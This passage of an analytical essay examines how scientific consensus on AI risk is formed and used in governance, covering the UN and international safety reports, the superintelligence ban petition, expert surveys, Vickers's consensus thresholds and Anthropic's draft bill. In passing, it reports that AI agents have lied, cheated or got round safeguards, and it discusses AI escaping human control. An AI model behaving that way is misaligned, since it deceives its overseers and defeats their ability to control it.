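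Delay would probably do more damage than softening the conclusions. The climate has changed little since 2020, but ChatGPT didn't exist then, so an AI report that took six years would describe systems nobody uses any more. Velasco and colleagues therefore want reports on AI to come out faster than those of the traditional panels, while keeping scientific assessment separate from regulation. The UN's radiation committee has kept the two separate since 1955.

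A possible compromise would be for governments to approve only a page or two of findings each year and leave everything else to the scientists. Those findings would be bland, but a minister could see from them which statements about AI the US and Chinese governments are both willing to approve, which the present arrangement can't show.

### Whether a joint text hides disagreement

Scientists also soften texts when no diplomats are involved, as the geneticists of the 1950s did when they hid their differences over radiation. John Beatty, who uncovered that case, and the political theorist Alfred Moore argue in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that scientists will pretend to agree if the public believes they have authority only when they all agree. Beatty and Moore think a conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the discussion, and that one sign of real discussion is a minority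 that still dissents but accepts that it had a fair hearing.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon makes a different complaint in *The Social Epistemology of NIH Consensus Conferences* (2007). For decades the US National Institutes of Health brought together panels of doctors and others who were not the leading researchers on the question. The panels heard the evidence and wrote a statement within about two and a half days. Solomon found that these conferences usually took place after the specialists had already agreed, so they spread a consensus more than they produced one. The conference on ulcers and bacteria, for example, met in 1994, ten years after Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria. If specialists still dispute a question, a panel can write a statement about it in a few days but can produce hardly any new evidence.

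Solomon's worry about timing applies to loss of control, where there is no settled view to announce. Beatty and Moore's worry applies to how the AI documents are phrased. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported Bengio as saying, when the panel's report came out, that science can't currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true whether the risk is 0.12 percent or 20 percent, so the sceptics and the concerned participants from the 2023 debate could all sign it without changing their views.

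Defenders of such documents answer that the authors can publish their dissent. The Safety Report's rules allow this, and the interim version included a page headed "Differing views". The 2025 edition states that its experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The 2026 edition has no section for dissent in its table of contents. It says that its contributors differ on some points but agree that constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI is necessary, which shows little agreement about risk.

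The UN panel discloses even less about its own divisions. Its report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous". Readers can't tell whether any of the 40 members rejected a point, or which members rejected which points.

The panel could instead adopt findings by a two-thirds vote and let dissenting members attach notes. Of its 40 members, 27 could then adopt a finding, and the other 13 could explain why they thought it was wrong.

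Published dissent has its own risks. A company facing regulation would quote the one hostile footnote and ignore the 39 people who disagreed with it. A nominee might also dissent because a ministry told her to. And readers can't tell from a footnote how many others had doubts but kept quiet.

Numerical probabilities would help with that last problem. The writers could each give an anonymous probability for a precisely worded claim, such as the one about model M, and the report could print the median and the range. Bengio's team already used forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute for the chapter on what AI will be able to do by 2030, so they know the method. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such figures mean little for extinction, and they could record that objection in a footnote.

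### Why research priorities are easier

In April 2025 more than 100 AI researchers, including Bengio, met in Singapore. They came from companies such as OpenAI and xAI and from American, Chinese and other universities. The meeting produced the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which was published on 8 May 2025 and is still cited in surveys of the field such as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026). The Singapore Consensus builds on the first Safety Report and divides the research needed into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use.

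The participants didn't have to agree on how dangerous AI is, and neither did the AI Impacts respondents who wanted more safety research. A researcher who is frightened of AI wants better tests so that people notice the danger in time, while a sceptic wants them because he expects them to show that those fears are mistaken.

Research priorities also threaten hardly anyone's interests. Calling for better ways to test models doesn't take a product away from any company, as declaring a certain kind of model too dangerous to release would. Rivals can benefit from the same discovery, as competing aircraft makers do when one learns why an engine fails. This probably explains why researchers from American companies and Chinese universities could sign the same document when their governments could agree on so little.

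A list of priorities is easy to accept partly because it can be long, so finding out how much the participants agreed would require asking them what to leave out. If they had been given $100 million to divide among the three areas, the frightened researcher might have put most of it into controlling systems that resist their operators, and the sceptic into testing the products people use today.

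## A proposed ban that would end on scientific consensus

The researchers who met in Singapore could agree on research priorities partly because no one stood to lose anything by it. Six months later, a petition called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, until scientists agree that it will be safe.

### The statement and its signatories

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* proposes "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. A note above the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders,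 Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a much lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". A system that beat every human at 60 percent of mental tasks but forgot everything overnight would meet the press release's definition but not the note's.

Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the open letter's launch on 22 October 2025. The first signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and five Nobel laureates, but also Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on the subject. By July 2026 the letter had 71,390 signatories. That total doesn't separate scientists from everyone else, so it is better evidence of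 public support than of scientific agreement.

The institute also commissioned a poll in which 64 percent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5 percent supported unregulated development. From this, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His figure counts everyone who didn't choose unregulated development, including anyone who had no opinion.

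The signatories don't all read their sentence the same way. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Stuff, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The petition therefore doesn't meet Miller's condition that people use their terms in the same sense, even leaving aside what "consensus" means.

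### Whether anyone could meet the condition

One of the sharpest critics of the ban was Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan. He debated Tegmark on Liron Shapira's podcast (transcribed in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*) and argued that any legal definition of superintelligence would cover systems that people want. His example was a model that has solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, writes better code than anyone and speeds up AI research. He expected such a model by about 2030 and didn't think it would be inherently dangerous. AI has already solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, so lawmakers might soon have to decide whether such a system counts as superintelligence.

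Ball also thinks the proposal is circular. Researchers would have to build at least large parts of superintelligence to find out whether it is safe, and the ban would forbid that. If governments exempted one approved group, that group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, reports that Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply written "never", but "until proven safe" worried him. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, who had imagined that the drafters added those conditions to please people like Ball.

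Others thought the conditions amounted to a permanent ban. A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met those conditions. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* called the proposal futile and potentially dangerous.

Scott Alexander replied that a vague statement is useful because it shows people how many others share their concern, and that specific plans can come later. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Campaigns do begin this way, but legislators eventually had to set an age for child labour, and to turn this statement into law they would have to specify how much scientific agreement would end the ban.

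In the debate, Tegmark suggested avoiding this problem with a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It would list unacceptable harms, and a company would have to convince independent experts with no financial stake that its system was unlikely to cause them. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. That partly answers Ball's objection about circularity, since the engineers do the calculation before the reactor exists. But they know how reactors fail, and as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, there is no such theory for AI. Ball added that aviation regulators don't ask for proof that a plane will never crash. They check claims about its parts, such as the alloy in a turbine blade, and it's hard to think of an equivalent for a system that can do almost anything.

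Tegmark's other example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. Roughly 10,000 children were affected, most of them in other countries. The FDA never approved the drug at the time because a reviewer kept asking for better evidence of safety, which supports his argument better than his own version does.

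The thalidomide example doesn't support the statement, though, because a handful of reviewers kept the drug off the American market without polling the world's pharmacologists. Ball remarked that Tegmark was now defending a licensing system and had spent little time on the ban itself.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes turning the ban into a treaty, enforced by a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would supervise training above 10²². The researchers estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those two models but couldn't train another on the same scale,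 so Ball's fear that a ban would catch ordinary systems has some basis.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might end once there is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and researchers have a record of solving related problems over several years. This improves on the statement, because experts can examine a method and its record before anyone builds superintelligence. But the treaty would also stop research that leads towards superintelligence, so the record would have to come from weaker systems. The details, presumably including what counts as "established", remain open to debate.

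### What a rule would have to specify

In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, names two criteria that could serve as the threshold. At least 95 percent of the relevant scientists must be willing to state a claim without hedging and call it an established fact, and their community must be large, international and diverse. Vickers says nobody has ever overturned a claim that met both criteria. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science*, calls such claims future-proof.

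Vickers's claim of no failures is hard to check, because nobody surveyed the scientists in most of the historical cases. For example, doctors agreed for about thirty years that excess acid caused ulcers. If Vickers is right, either fewer than 95 percent of them would have called it a fact or they were not diverse enough as a group, but it is too late to survey them.

Vickers has since tested how much agreement a survey finds on a claim that hardly any scientist disputes. For *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024), coordinators at 30 institutions in 12 countries emailed 20,085 scientists the single statement that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Of the 6,807 who answered, 93.2 percent agreed. Under a strict 95 percent rule, there would be no consensus about the cause of COVID-19.

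Among the physicists, 93.5 percent agreed, so ignorance of medicine doesn't explain the shortfall. Vickers and colleagues suspect that some respondents think science never puts anything beyond doubt, and that others enjoy being contrary. One respondent said that the virus only triggers the disease, while lifestyle and other illnesses help to cause it.

The survey's closing date also affected the result. After the first 4,505 answers, agreement stood at 95.2 percent, enough to meet the rule's threshold. Only about 89 percent of the remaining 2,302 respondents agreed, which brought the total below the threshold.

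Wording had a larger effect. At CONICET, Argentina's main public research body, only 78 percent agreed. When the team asked again, using a Spanish version saying that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes the disease, 142 of 143 respondents agreed. Vickers and colleagues sensibly propose treating about 93 percent, rather than 100, as the mark of a solid consensus on a claim worded like their original.

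They left out scientists in industry, mostly because their email addresses aren't public. In AI, that choice would matter a great deal, because companies employ many of the people who know the strongest models best, and those people often own shares that a ban would make worthless.

An invented rule shows what a parliament would have to write down:

The ban on a given design ends if at least 90 percent of respondents in each of two surveys, six months apart, agree that the design has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping human control within ten years. The organisers invite 1,000 people, chosen at random from authors at listed conferences on AI and computer security. They exclude anyone paid by an AI developer, and the result counts only if at least half reply.

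The rule requires two surveys because a single one can pass by luck. If true support is 89 percent and 500 people reply, there is about a 26 percent chance that at least 90 percent of them agree. If the organisers drew a new sample every three months and a single pass were enough, the chance of ending the ban within a year would be about 70 percent. If they ran only two surveys and both had to pass, it would be about 7 percent. Frequent surveys are becoming practical, since C-SCOPE, a network based at Durham, has provisional agreements with more than 80 institutions to survey scientists repeatedly.

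The last condition could backfire by giving opponents a reason not to reply. Suppose 480 people agree and 40 disagree. The survey passes, with 520 replies and 92 percent in favour. If the 40 opponents had ignored the email, it would have failed because 480 replies are too few. A reply rate of one half may also be unachievable, as Vickers and colleagues got 34 percent for a survey that takes ten seconds.

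### The AI Impacts answers under three rules

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 did not ask about the safety of any particular design, but its answers show how far opinion is from any demanding rule. Since 37.8 to 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10 percent chance, 48.6 to 62.2 percent put it lower. Suppose a government would lift the ban if experts agreed that the chance is below 10 percent:

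| Agreement required | Wording with most support (62.2%) | Wording with least support (48.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | Passes | Fails |
| Two thirds | Fails | Fails |
| 95% | Fails | Fails |

Whoever words the question can decide the result under a simple majority, but not under the 95 percent rule. Even with the most favourable wording, about 87 percent of the worried respondents would have to lower their estimates for the claim to pass. In the 2024 survey, over half of 1,580 researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, so the claim would have failed even under a simple majority.

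A 10 percent chance of extinction is also hard to call safe. If the government asked for agreement that the chance is below 1 percent, it could not get a majority on any wording of the question, because at least half of the respondents to each version gave 5 percent or more.

The condition may still be possible to meet. A researcher who puts the chance at 20 percent for AI in general might put it far lower for one design with years of good test results. The opposite claim, that the chance is at least 10 percent, fails the 95 percent rule just as clearly. If neither side can show a consensus, the result depends on which side has the burden of proof.

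### Who gains while experts disagree

Under the statement, the burden of proof falls on those who want to build superintelligence, and the ban stays in place as long as disagreement continues. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the US Congress puts the burden on the government instead.

Politico revealed Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on 16 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would examine the models and have 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. AI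 companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. According to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026), the department would then have to ask a judge to block the release.

| | Who has to persuade whom | Of what | If experts stay divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developers persuade scientists and the public | Superintelligence will be safe and controllable | The ban stays |
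| Tegmark's regulator | The company persuades independent experts | The harms are acceptably small | Probably no release |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government persuades a court | A model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The model comes out |

Suppose half of the experts think a new model has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within 20 years, and the other half say 0.1 percent. The first two rules would probably stop it, but the draft bill would allow its sale because even the worried half don't claim the danger is imminent. The concerned participants in the 2023 debate, who put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, couldn't have met that test either.

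Agreement about the general danger wouldn't help the government much. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thinks a major AI disaster by 2050 is more likely than not, but a judge would want to know which model will cause it and when.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and argues that it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes Anthropic as being on the defensive. Anthropic called its proposals "sensible policies" and promised to rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

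There is a case for putting the burden of proof on the government. A court can enforce the draft's test, which Neely rightly prefers to a page of voluntary principles. Officials who needed no evidence could also block the products of companies they disliked. Anthropic had its own interest in this requirement, since US officials had made it suspend two models earlier in the year.

In a passage included in The Cognitive Revolution's version of the debate, *Superintelligence*, Ball argues that anyone who wants to require approval before release has a high burden of proof, because approval systems lock in old assumptions. The FDA, for instance, looks for average results in large groups of patients, an approach poorly suited to modern treatments tailored to one person's cancer. Tegmark replies that the makers of thalidomide didn't foresee its harm, so the company should do the research, and politicians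 shouldn't have to explain in advance how a product might kill people.

Either burden of proof gives somebody a reason to keep the experts divided. Under a 95 percent rule, 51 dissenters among 1,000 experts are enough to prevent a consensus. If experts had to agree on the danger before a government could act, companies would want to find 51 who doubted it. If experts had to agree on safety before anyone could build superintelligence, campaigners who never want it built would look for 51 who doubted it was safe. Neither group would have to bribe anyone, because it could use industrial selection, which means funding researchers whose work already favours its position.

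Shapira thinks the policies people favor follow from how likely they think catastrophe is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control without regulation at over 90 percent, while Ball said about 0.1 percent. (The Cognitive Revolution gives Ball's figure as 0.01 percent and adds that he later said he had made it up on the spot.) This difference explains much of their disagreement over policy, but not all of it. Ball most fears a small group controlling AI and, through it, everyone else, and he thinks licensing makes this more likely. In the formula for releasing a model, that fear raises the level of risk he should accept.

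### Whether science can keep up

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at METR, accepts that governments should usually wait for science. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court, which throws out rumours about a defendant even when they are informative. Scientists likewise exclude many arguments that a perfectly rational person would consider. This makes science slow, but it lets people with different starting beliefs agree on a few solid facts. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra estimates that scientific consensus took about another eighty years. She still wouldn't relax the rules in general, because she expects that to produce vaccine bans more often than good AI policy.

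For AI, however, she thinks the same caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed", because the technology changes faster than scientists can study it. Her example is a METR trial in which programmers' tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. With the tools of early 2025, AI seemed to make experienced programmers slightly slower. When METR tried to repeat the trial with the tools of late 2025, the design no longer worked. Programmers were so reluctant to work without AI that some left the study and others changed which tasks they worked on.

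Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of her tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If all the tasks are the same length, it saves her 25 percent of her time overall. But if she keeps the tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial because she refuses to do them by hand, the trial will find no saving. The better the tools become, the more tasks she will keep out.

Cotra is nevertheless fairly hopeful. People used to argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and everyone now knows that people do all three. There are also thousands of public examples of agents that lie, cheat or get round safeguards. She thinks researchers have a chance of reaching a consensus strong enough to justify serious technical standards before it is too late, and that rapid progress in AI could speed up agreement. She gives no number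 for that chance in her essay, though a reader asked how good it was.

The questions she lists as settled were about things anyone could eventually observe. It is harder to establish whether people will keep control of a system that doesn't exist yet, and even a thousand examples of today's agents cheating can't do so. But she is asking for less agreement than the statement requires, because technical standards need agreement that a danger is worth guarding against, while ending the ban needs agreement that the danger has gone. Slow science also threatens lives only if companies keep building while the scientists argue. Under the ban, it would delay medicines and other benefits.

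### "Experts agree" on self-improving AI

On 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the statement, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). It begins with the words "Experts agree", and the claimed consensus is that the rush towards AI that can build better versions of itself will quickly create systems "we cannot control" and could cost millions of lives. Lower down, the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, says only that "most experts" believe people will lose the ability to monitor, understand or control AI if they let it improve itself autonomously.

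The page cites no survey for either version. It names people who signed a statement against Anthropic, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI. But the list of signatories, like the one for "Pacing the Frontier", leaves out anyone who declined to sign.

Evidence from elsewhere supports a milder claim. In the survey that Sandle reported that month, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI, which is a view about policy. The company employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" warned that automated AI research *might* outrun human control. Ball doubts the idea of a runaway process, noting that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers. Tegmark answers that humans were involved in all of those processes and might not be involved in this one. One sceptic doesn't refute a consensus, but the institute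 would need to show that his view is unusual.

Aguirre's version could still be true. In 2023 the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-like outcome from loss of control at 10 percent. If that person thought there was a 20 percent chance that companies would let AI improve itself without supervision, and that all of the danger came from this, their estimate of the chance of disaster once companies did so would be 50 percent. AI Impacts didn't ask for those two probabilities separately, so its survey can neither confirm nor rule out Aguirre's claim.

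The stronger version, that experts agree such systems *will* escape control, doesn't fit all of the institute's own evidence. The page quotes Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. That estimate is alarming, but someone can hold it and still think humanity will probably stay in control.
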